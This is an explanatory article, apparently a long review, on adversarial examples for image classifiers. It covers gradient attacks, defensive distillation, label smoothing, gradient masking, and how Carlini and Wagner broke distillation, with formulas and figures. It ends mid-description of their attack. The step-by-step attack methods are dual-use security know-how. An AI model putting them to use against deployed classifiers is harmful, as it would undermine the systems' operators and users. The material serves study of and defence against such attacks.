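# Defensive distillation and ensemble adversarial training: the robustness they reported and how it held up under stronger attacks

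## Adversarial examples, attacks and what a robustness figure means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-studied cases are images: a person sees no difference, and the model takes a dog for an airplane. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks make such errors, and they have proposed many ways of training networks to resist them. Two well-known ones are defensive distillation, from 2015, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and ensemble adversarial training, from 2017, which trains a network partly on adversarial examples made against other networks. Both came with impressive measurements, and both later met attacks that undid much of the gain. (In papers from 2026 "distillation defence" often means stopping outsiders from training a copy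 of a language model on its outputs, as it does for Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, and that is a different subject.)

A model can do well under attack because it has few adversarial examples near its inputs, or because it has many that the attack fails to find. Only the first is robustness, and a single test result is not enough to tell which reason applies.

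### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

To an image classifier, a picture is a list of numbers, x, one for each pixel and colour, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Most experiments in this field use one of three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes, 3,072 numbers each) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, often about 150,000 numbers each). From x the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

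pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. A loss function, L(x, y), measures how wrong the network is on an image x whose true class is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives the true class. It is close to zero when p(y) is near 1 and grows as p(y) falls.

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for each value, and the entry's sign gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss. One backward pass through the network produces every entry, so the gradient takes little computation.

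"Slightly" needs a measure too. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ between the original and the altered image.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single number.

The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can give very different measures of the same change. Shifting every color value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of only 0.03 but an L0 distance of 1,024, because every pixel changes. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 distance of 1 but the largest possible L∞ distance. The L2 distance is about 1.7 in both cases.

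The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Papers write practically the same budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on the pixel scale. None of the norms used to set these budgets matches human perception well, and a real attacker need not respect any of them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) still defend the convention because a model that fails such a test is almost certainly unsafe in realistic conditions, even though passing does not show that a model is safe.

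An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it output a particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, so success with one is stronger evidence against a model. Resisting untargeted attacks is harder for a defence, so a claim to do so is more demanding.

### From one gradient step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient. The method treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. Under an L∞ budget, the best move is then to shift every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

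x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A linear example shows why this works so well. The score is the sum of 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.02. If every input moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, each contributes a drop of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the score falls by 1,000 × 0.002 = 2.0. If the directions are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score (one standard deviation) is 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.06. Both perturbations have the same L∞ norm, but the first moves the score about 32 times as far. If the score is the log-odds of the correct answer in a two-class problem, a fall of 2.0 can reduce the model's confidence in the right class from 73% to 27%.

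The gap between the aligned and random shifts widens with the size of the image, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the random shift only with the square root of that number. This gap also explains why a model can tolerate random noise and still misclassify images under attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of size ε added to each pixel, FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of test images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

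FGSM pushes the image away from its true class and leaves open where it lands. On ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, the result is often a dull mistake between two kinds of sled dog. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore aimed at the class with the lowest predicted probability, here called ℓ. The single-step version, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) names "step l.l.", is

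x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, ℓ))

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss, which is measured against the wrong label. Many later papers call this attack Step-LL.

Real networks are not straight lines, and the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss at the far end of a big step. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM did about as much damage to an ImageNet classifier at a small ε as at an ε of 32 (out of 255). Their remedy was to take many small steps of size α and compute a fresh gradient after each one. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method:

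x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Clip moves any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit, and keeps the result a valid image. Each iteration corrects the direction of the previous one, and the straight-line approximation has to hold only over a distance of α. In their experiments, α was one unit of pixel brightness, and they used 20 steps for a budget of 16. The least-likely-class attack can be iterated in the same way, with the sign reversed. Even one extra step can strengthen the attack. On an undefended Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured an error rate of 69.6% under Step-LL and 86.3% under a two-step version with the same budget.

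Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, uses the same update but begins at a random point inside the budget:

x₀ = x + random δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,  xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Proj returns the nearest point within the budget, which for L∞ is the same as clipping. The random start helps when the loss behaves oddly at the original image, and it lets the attacker run the search several times and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated points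 with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

### What the attacker knows

All of these formulas need the gradient of some model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and weights and uses the target's own gradient. Assuming this much knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Robustness to white-box attackers also implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the reverse.

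In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an image on another model and submits it to the target, without needing the target's weights. This works because an adversarial example that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture, even one trained on different images. An undefended Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of ordinary ImageNet test images. Tramèr and colleagues report that its error rate rises to 43.8% on Step-LL images crafted on a different network, Inception v4, compared with 69.6% in the white-box version of the attack. Iterative attacks do more damage than single-step ones to the model they are computed on, but early experiments found that they transferred less often, perhaps because they fit that model's peculiarities too closely.

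Query attacks use the target model's outputs. If the model returns probabilities, an attacker can change the input slightly, measure how the probabilities change and estimate the gradient numerically. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary between classes towards the original image, but this takes many more queries.

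In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues combined the two black-box routes. They started with 100 digit images, used the target model to label them, and trained a substitute model on those labels. They then added new images along the directions in which the substitute's output changed fastest, had the target label those as well, and repeated the cycle. After 800 queries to digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services, FGSM images made on the substitute fooled the classifiers at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is a large change, so these rates are stronger evidence that query access is enough for an attack than that subtle changes are.

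### Reading a robustness figure

Papers report the outcome of an attack in at least three ways. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 50 of those 90. Robust accuracy, the share of all images still classified correctly under attack, is 40%. The error rate is 60%, because it includes the 10 images that the model misclassified before the attack. The attack success rate, if it counts only images that the model originally classified correctly, is 50 out of 90, or 56%. A targeted success rate would be lower if some of the 50 were assigned to a class that the attacker did not choose.

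An error rate under attack can overstate how often the attack worked, because it includes images that the network gets wrong anyway. Inception v3 misclassified 43.8% of the transferred images, but it also misclassified 22.0% of the clean ones. Assuming those stayed wrong, the attack turned roughly 28% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Papers also differ on what counts as an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues observe that some papers require the original image to be classified correctly and others do not, and Kurakin and colleagues call every image that their methods generate "adversarial", including those that the network still gets right. Readers therefore need the clean accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attack to interpret a robustness figure.

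Even with all of that, the figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Researchers can't test every perturbation. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. They run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed one shows only that this search found nothing. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore lists an attack's failure rate separately from true robustness, which is intractable to compute. If a second attack fools the model in the example above on 15 more images, its measured robust accuracy drops from 40% to 25%, even though the model has not changed. A mathematical proof could supply a lower bound, but proofs are much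 harder to obtain for networks of useful size.

Current practice, sensibly, is to attack each image with several methods and count it as robust only if all of them fail. The usual benchmark, AutoAttack, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with a third gradient-based attack and a query attack, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains. Many models that had looked reliable lost much of their reported accuracy under it. The resulting figure is still an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% robust accuracy at a given ε does not describe the images that are easiest to attack, some of which may fail at a far smaller ε.

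Gradient masking, Papernot and colleagues' term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, is the most important reason an upper bound can be misleading. If a network's loss is perfectly flat for a short distance around an image and then rises steeply within the budget, the gradient at the image is zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged and I-FGSM never leaves the starting point. The adversarial example still exists, and an attacker who crafts the image on an ordinary network, or who finds the slope by queries, may well reach it.

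In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list signs of gradient masking. Something is wrong if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, since the attacker with more to work with should do at least as well. It is also suspicious if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or if attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not reduce accuracy to zero. They examined nine defences that were presented at one leading conference and claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

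These were adaptive attacks, meaning that the attackers designed them with knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker works out why the standard attack fails and changes the loss function, the starting point or the source of gradients accordingly. One working attack refutes a defence, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it is robust. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only tools already in the literature. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a reason to treat even a good AutoAttack score as provisional.

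## 2015 to 2016: defensive distillation and the robustness it reported

Defensive distillation adapts a method for making neural networks smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to give a small network, which takes less compute to run, the accuracy of a large network or a group of networks. Their method trains the small network to reproduce the large one's probabilities, either alone or together with the class labels.

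The probabilities contain information that the labels lack. A trained network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. This shows which digits each 2 resembles, but probabilities this small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy loss. Hinton and colleagues made them larger by dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

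pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Three classes with logits of 10, 5 and 0 have probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at T = 1, and 41.9%, 32.7% and 25.4% at T = 20. The classes stay in the same order at any temperature, so the network gives the same answer.

The small network trains at the same high temperature, then runs at T = 1 after training. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 800 units made 146 test errors after ordinary training. A larger network made 67. When the smaller network was also trained to match the larger one's outputs at T = 20, it made 74.

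Later that year, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the high temperature and dropped the compression. They gave the second network the same architecture as the first, because they wanted it to resist attacks and did not need it to be smaller. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the training images with their ordinary "hard" labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0.
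2. Train a first network, F, on these labels with its softmax at a high temperature T.
3. Run F on the same images, still at temperature T, and replace each hard label with the probabilities that F produces. These are the soft labels.
4. Train a second network, Fᵈ, with the same architecture and temperature, on the soft labels.

The defender then uses Fᵈ at T = 1. The method requires one extra training run and does not slow the network down in use.

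### Three arguments for the defence

Papernot and colleagues offered three theoretical arguments, which they described as an initial step and not a definitive case.

They first argued that soft labels prevent overconfidence. With a hard label, the loss is −log Fₜ(X), where t is the correct class, and training can always reduce it by pushing the other probabilities closer to zero. This happens even if the image is ambiguous, such as a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. A soft label of 60% for 7 and 40% for 1 records the resemblance. The loss for the second network is

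−Σᵢ Fᵢ(X) · log Fᵢᵈ(X)

Every class now contributes to the loss in proportion to its probability, which should keep the network from fitting the training images too tightly. But the paper acknowledges that this loss is smallest when Fᵈ(X) equals F(X), so ideal training would just reproduce the first network's outputs. It argues that real training only approximates this ideal and uses a finite number of images, and it reports that the second network did resist attacks better in experiments. This doesn't explain why imperfect training should make the network more robust.

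Their next argument was about the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which measures how fast each class probability changes with each input number. Let g = Σₗ exp(zₗ/T), so that Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)/g. The quotient rule gives

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/g²) · [ g · ∂exp(zᵢ/T)/∂xⱼ − exp(zᵢ/T) · ∂g/∂xⱼ ]

Differentiating each exponential brings out a factor of 1/T. Collecting the terms gives

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · (exp(zᵢ/T)/g²) · Σₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ) · exp(zₗ/T)

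Papernot et al. concluded that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, both through the factor 1/T and because T divides the logits inside the exponentials. An attacker would then need larger changes to the input to change the output.

The factor 1/T does make the probabilities less sensitive as T rises, but the exponentials can make them more sensitive. Suppose two classes have logits that differ by 20, and the gap changes at a rate of 1 as some pixel changes. The derivative of the leading class's probability p is then p(1 − p)/T. At T = 1, p is almost exactly 1 and the derivative is about 0.000000002. At T = 10, p is 88% and the derivative is about 0.01, roughly five million times larger. So for a very confident network, raising the temperature can make the probabilities more sensitive, and lowering it can make the gradients almost disappear without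 changing the predicted class for any image.

The return to T = 1 is also a problem, because the factor 1/T then no longer reduces the network's sensitivity. The paper offers the intuition that the weights learned at high temperature stay the same and so still encode the lower sensitivity, but it acknowledges that "further formal analysis is needed". This is a large gap, since an attacker only ever faces the network at T = 1.

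The last argument used a theorem from learning theory. Under this theorem, a training method generalizes, meaning that it also does well on new data, if it is stable and minimizes the error on its training data, at least as the dataset grows. A method is stable if swapping one training example changes the loss on any input by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The paper argued that, at a suitable temperature, two training sets that differ in one example produce nearly identical soft labels, so distillation is stable and the distilled network should generalize well.

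They acknowledged that they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalizes better than an ordinary one, which is hard to prove for neural networks because their training problems are non-convex. Even a proof would not have established robustness to adversarial examples, because the theorem concerns new images from the same source as the training images, and the paper notes that adversarial examples need not come from that source.

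Much of this reasoning treats adversarial examples as a result of overfitting. Carlini and Wagner described the hope that reducing overfitting might remove the examples if they lie in "blind spots" of a highly non-linear network. There is much less reason to expect this if they arise because networks behave almost linearly, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. The distillation paper itself calls adversarial examples "not a traditional overfitting problem" when it explains why it does not compare distillation with standard methods against overfitting.

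### The saliency-map attack

The headline results depend on one iterative attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had introduced it shortly before. It is a targeted white-box attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, so its natural measure is L0, the number of altered pixels. Against a digit classifier, it works like this:

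1. Compute the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel.
2. For each pair of pixels, add up α, the effect of brightening both on the target class, and β, the effect on all the other classes together.
3. Discard any pair unless α is positive and β is negative. Of the rest, choose the pair with the largest value of −α × β.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness and leave them out of later searches.
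5. Stop if the network now outputs the target class or if the limit on changed pixels leaves no room for another pair. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The attack considers pairs because few single pixels pass the test in step 3. In the paper's example, one pixel has an α of 5 and a β of 0.1, and another has an α of −0.5 and a β of −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have an α of 4.5 and a β of −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55. The search is greedy. It takes the best pair at each step and never undoes a choice, so if it fails, some other set of pixels might still have worked.

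On an undefended digit classifier, the attack made the classifier output the chosen class in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. Successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Human participants classified 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They still classified about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, but only 71% when it had changed more. Based on this result, the distillation experiments limited the attack to changing 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

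The original attack takes its derivatives from the logits, because the softmax produces extreme values that make it harder to rank the pixels. The defence's developers told Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, that they had instead used the softmax output, where the temperature acts, when they attacked distilled networks.

### Attack success at different temperatures

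Papernot and colleagues trained two nine-layer convolutional networks. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%. They picked 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes, for 900 attempts per network. They stopped an attempt once it had changed more than 112 input features. A feature is one pixel in MNIST and one colour value of a pixel in CIFAR-10.

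This table gives the share of the 900 attempts that reached their target. The temperature listed is the one used in training, and every network ran at T = 1 under attack.

| Training temperature | CIFAR-10, attack success | MNIST, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
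| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

On MNIST, the attack reached its target in about 863 of 900 attempts without the defence and in about 4 of 900 at T = 100. Above T = 20, the number of successes varies by only a handful, probably due to chance.

Some of the CIFAR-10 figures are inconsistent. In the paper's text, the attack success rate falls from 89.9% to 16.76% at T = 20, but the table lists 87.89% and 18.23%. The final rate is below 5% in the conclusion but 5.11% in the table. Either way, the rate fell steeply as the temperature rose and then levelled off.

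"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" suggests that the curve flattens once the soft labels are about as even as they can be. With ten classes, perfectly even probabilities would all be 0.10. The CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, so raising T further could smooth the labels only slightly.

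At T = 1 the procedure still trains two networks and uses soft labels, but it gives almost no protection. The attack's success rate fell by only five percentage points on MNIST and rose by about five on CIFAR-10. This shows that a second round of training achieves little on its own. It isn't a clean test of the argument about soft labels, because at T = 1 those labels are often close to hard ones.

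Distillation reduced accuracy only slightly. Across all temperatures, the MNIST network lost less than 1.28 percentage points and the CIFAR-10 network at most 1.37. At T = 20, accuracy on MNIST fell to 99.05%, which nearly doubled the error rate, from 0.49% to 0.95%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly at that temperature, to 81.39%.

The distilled networks were also more confident in use. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence over all test images, counting each misclassified image as zero, rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the T = 20 network classified 81.39% of images correctly, its confidence on those images must have averaged more than 99%, even though the labels it was trained on were meant to prevent overconfidence.

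### Smaller gradients and more changed pixels

The paper reports that defensive distillation reduced gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Without distillation, the average gradient size was above 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908.

Papernot and his colleagues took these tiny gradients as evidence that the network had become smoother around each image, so that an attacker would have to change more of the image to alter the answer. But the 32-bit arithmetic in these experiments could not represent values below 10⁻⁴⁰ at full precision. Gradients can also shrink this much when the softmax is saturated, and Carlini and Wagner soon found that training at temperature T had mainly made the logits about T times larger, which saturates the softmax.

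The paper also estimated robustness directly, defining it as the smallest change that alters a network's answer, averaged over images. Nobody can compute that minimum for networks like these, so the paper used the number of features that JSMA changed as an estimate. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of features without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, an increase of 790%. The T = 20 figure is given as 14.08% in a summary elsewhere in the paper. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.39% to about 2.6%.

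The MNIST result is very close to the attack's own limit of 112 pixels, or 14.29%. If failed attempts were averaged in at that limit, as they were for one average in the earlier JSMA paper, the figure mostly reflects the limit. Even if they were not, the smallest change that JSMA finds is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would succeed.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) presented the work under the same title at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on 24 May 2016. Their closing slide listed a large reduction in attack success, a smoother model, low overhead and an acceptable effect on accuracy.

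Two months later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, added a test with FGSM. They used the same MNIST architecture and all 10,000 test images, and let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100. This extended the evidence from large changes to a few pixels to smaller changes to many pixels, measured in L∞. But like the earlier attack, FGSM relies on the distilled network's own gradients, so the test was not an independent check.

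### The comparison with label smoothing

Distillation requires training an extra network to obtain soft labels. Label smoothing, already used to improve accuracy, creates them directly by slightly lowering the target for the correct class and raising the others equally. Papernot and colleagues tried it on MNIST with targets of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with under 1% for the distilled network.

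They attributed the difference to the information in the soft labels about which classes resemble each other. Their own table gives some reason to doubt this, because distillation at T = 1 also uses a first network's probabilities, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time there. The high training temperature seems more important, though the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the soft labels.

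David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow, who had seen an early draft of the distillation paper by Nicolas Papernot and his coauthors, found that label smoothing gave partial protection against FGSM. Papernot and his coauthors suggested that smoothing might stop simple attacks that take little computation, but not stronger iterative ones.

Later evidence complicates that explanation. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, mixed the hard label y with an even distribution over K classes:

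yₖ(smoothed) = (1 − a) · yₖ + a/K

They got the best results against PGD with a = 0.9, which on CIFAR-10 sets the target to 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each other class. Their network's accuracy was 94.74% on clean images and about 75% under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The same architecture without smoothing scored 0% under PGD. So smoothing, at least when this heavy, could also defend against a standard iterative attack.

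But the smoothed network's protection failed against stronger attacks. A self-tuning version of PGD reduced its accuracy to 6.86%, and an attack that restarts from 20 deliberately varied points reduced it to 0.15%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only slightly under the same two attacks, from 51.24% under PGD to 49.35% and 49.13%. FGSM also reduced the smoothed network's accuracy more than 20-step PGD did, which is a classic sign of gradient masking.

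Fu and colleagues attribute the effect to the loss, where smoothing adds a penalty that grows with the gap between the correct logit and the others, so training keeps the gaps small. In their experiments, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 at a = 0.9. Distillation at high temperature has the opposite effect on the logits, but both methods change the outputs that guide attacks.

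### Untested attacks and the arms race

In the 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that their tests were narrow and that defensive distillation could still be vulnerable to other attacks. They named genetic algorithms, L-BFGS (an optimization method that earlier researchers had used to search for changes that were small in L2 distance), and FGSM, which they tested the following year. They thought distillation would probably help against these too, citing early results on label smoothing, and called for tests with other distance measures.

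The paper's experiments include no transfer attacks, an omission that is harder to explain because it justifies its white-box setting partly by citing such attacks. A transfer test would have been especially useful because it does not depend on the distilled network's own gradients.

In the August 2016 paper that broke defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner called the initial analysis "very promising" and described the defence as one of the only ones to offer strong security guarantees. It worked with any feed-forward network and needed only one retraining step.

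The authors claimed that defensive distillation would not start an arms race between attackers and defenders. They reasoned that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model, and that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could use that knowledge. The first reason was weak for JSMA, at least, because its greedy search never undoes a choice and so can miss adversarial examples on any network. As for the second, an attacker who knows about the temperature can divide the logits by T before computing the gradients.

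## 2016 to 2017: how defensive distillation was broken and what its authors answered

The attack that broke defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner published in July 2016, relies on that division. It works because training at a high temperature makes the logits much larger but barely moves the boundaries between classes.

### Why the gradients vanish

During training, defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature T before computing the loss. A network trained at T = 100 can therefore reach the same loss as an ordinary network by making every logit 100 times larger, for instance by multiplying its last layer's weights and biases by 100. To check whether this happens, Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of each image's logits (their L1 norm). The mean was 5.8 for an undistilled MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large.

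When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax no longer scales these logits down. Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives an image logits of (5, 0), and the gap between them closes at a rate of 50 as the attacker moves the image in some direction. In the distilled network, the logits are (500, 0) and the gap closes at a rate of 5,000.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network at T = 1 | Distilled network, logits divided by 100 |
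|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (5, 0) | (500, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.0067 |
| Size of the loss gradient | 0.33 | 4 × 10⁻²¹⁴ | 0.33 |
| Distance at which the classes tie | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the middle column's gradient as zero. An attack that follows this gradient gets no direction in which to change the image. Dividing the logits by 100 restores the gradient. It doesn't change which logit is larger, so the network gives every image the same label as before, and the same images are still adversarial examples.

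This also answers the argument about the Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues had shown that a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive "for fixed values of the logits", but training doesn't keep the logits fixed. If they grow in proportion to T, their derivatives grow by the same factor and cancel the 1/T in the formula. The distilled network is then as sensitive at its training temperature as an ordinary one. At T = 1 its probabilities barely react to small changes in the input, but only because the softmax is saturated. Papernot and colleagues had suggested that the weights would carry the lower sensitivity over to T = 1, but they carry over the larger logits instead.

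### Repairing the saliency-map attack

The defence's developers had run JSMA, their saliency-map attack, on the softmax output, where the derivatives vanish. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the logits by T before the softmax, score each pixel by α − β instead of −α × β, and search single pixels instead of pairs.

Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever a pixel adds to the target class's probability it takes away from the other classes, and β in the new score equals −α. The attack therefore picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. This also explains why Carlini and Wagner could search single pixels instead of pairs without weakening the attack, a change that made each search take several hundred times less computation.

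On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The original attack had succeeded less than 1% of the time. This shows that the original attack's low success rate was poor evidence of how many adversarial examples there were. Against an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks and said the comparison was not entirely fair, so the difference doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker.

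JSMA in its first published form takes derivatives of the logits, so a saturated softmax can't affect it. It still fails on distilled networks, because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the target's logit from 10 to 20 and a very unlikely class's logit from −40 to −20. That class still has almost no probability, so the change helps the attacker. But β is now positive, so JSMA rejects the pixel.

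Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger, but scale alone can't be the reason. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, which leaves their signs and the ranking of the pixel pairs unchanged. The distilled network's logits must also differ in their proportions, perhaps because soft labels lead training to adjust the logits of unlikely classes. Carlini and Wagner don't measure this in either of their two papers.

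### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner followed the repaired JSMA with a stronger attack that needs no knowledge of the temperature. It looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network output a chosen class t. "The network outputs t" is an awkward condition for gradient methods, so they replaced it with a loss f and minimized a sum:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the image towards the target class. The constant c sets the balance between them. The loss is a margin between logits:

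f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ (kappa) at 0, f is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target, and zero otherwise. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds all others by κ, so the network misclassifies the input with more confidence.

They chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With random targets on MNIST, the logit margin succeeded every time, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded but needed larger changes to the image. These networks were undistilled, so the softmax can hinder an attack even without distillation. For one of the rejected losses, the average gradient was about 0.000001 at the original image and 0.5 at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start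 the search is then far too large later, when the search should also keep the change small.

The attack also has to produce a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Clipping can leave the search stuck at a value far outside the range, where the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each value as

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image. They also rounded the result to the 256 brightness levels that a real image file can store, and counted a success only if the rounded image still fooled the network.

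They used a form of binary search to find the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the image more than necessary. They found that the smallest working c gave a change within 30% of the best available one in 98% of cases. The search also compensates for distillation. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, f is also 100 times larger, and the search finds a c about 100 times smaller.

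That is the L2 attack. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change had helped least, until it could no longer find an adversarial example. JSMA instead starts with no pixels and adds them. For L∞, penalizing only the largest change had made the search alternate between two pixels, so they penalized every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each success.

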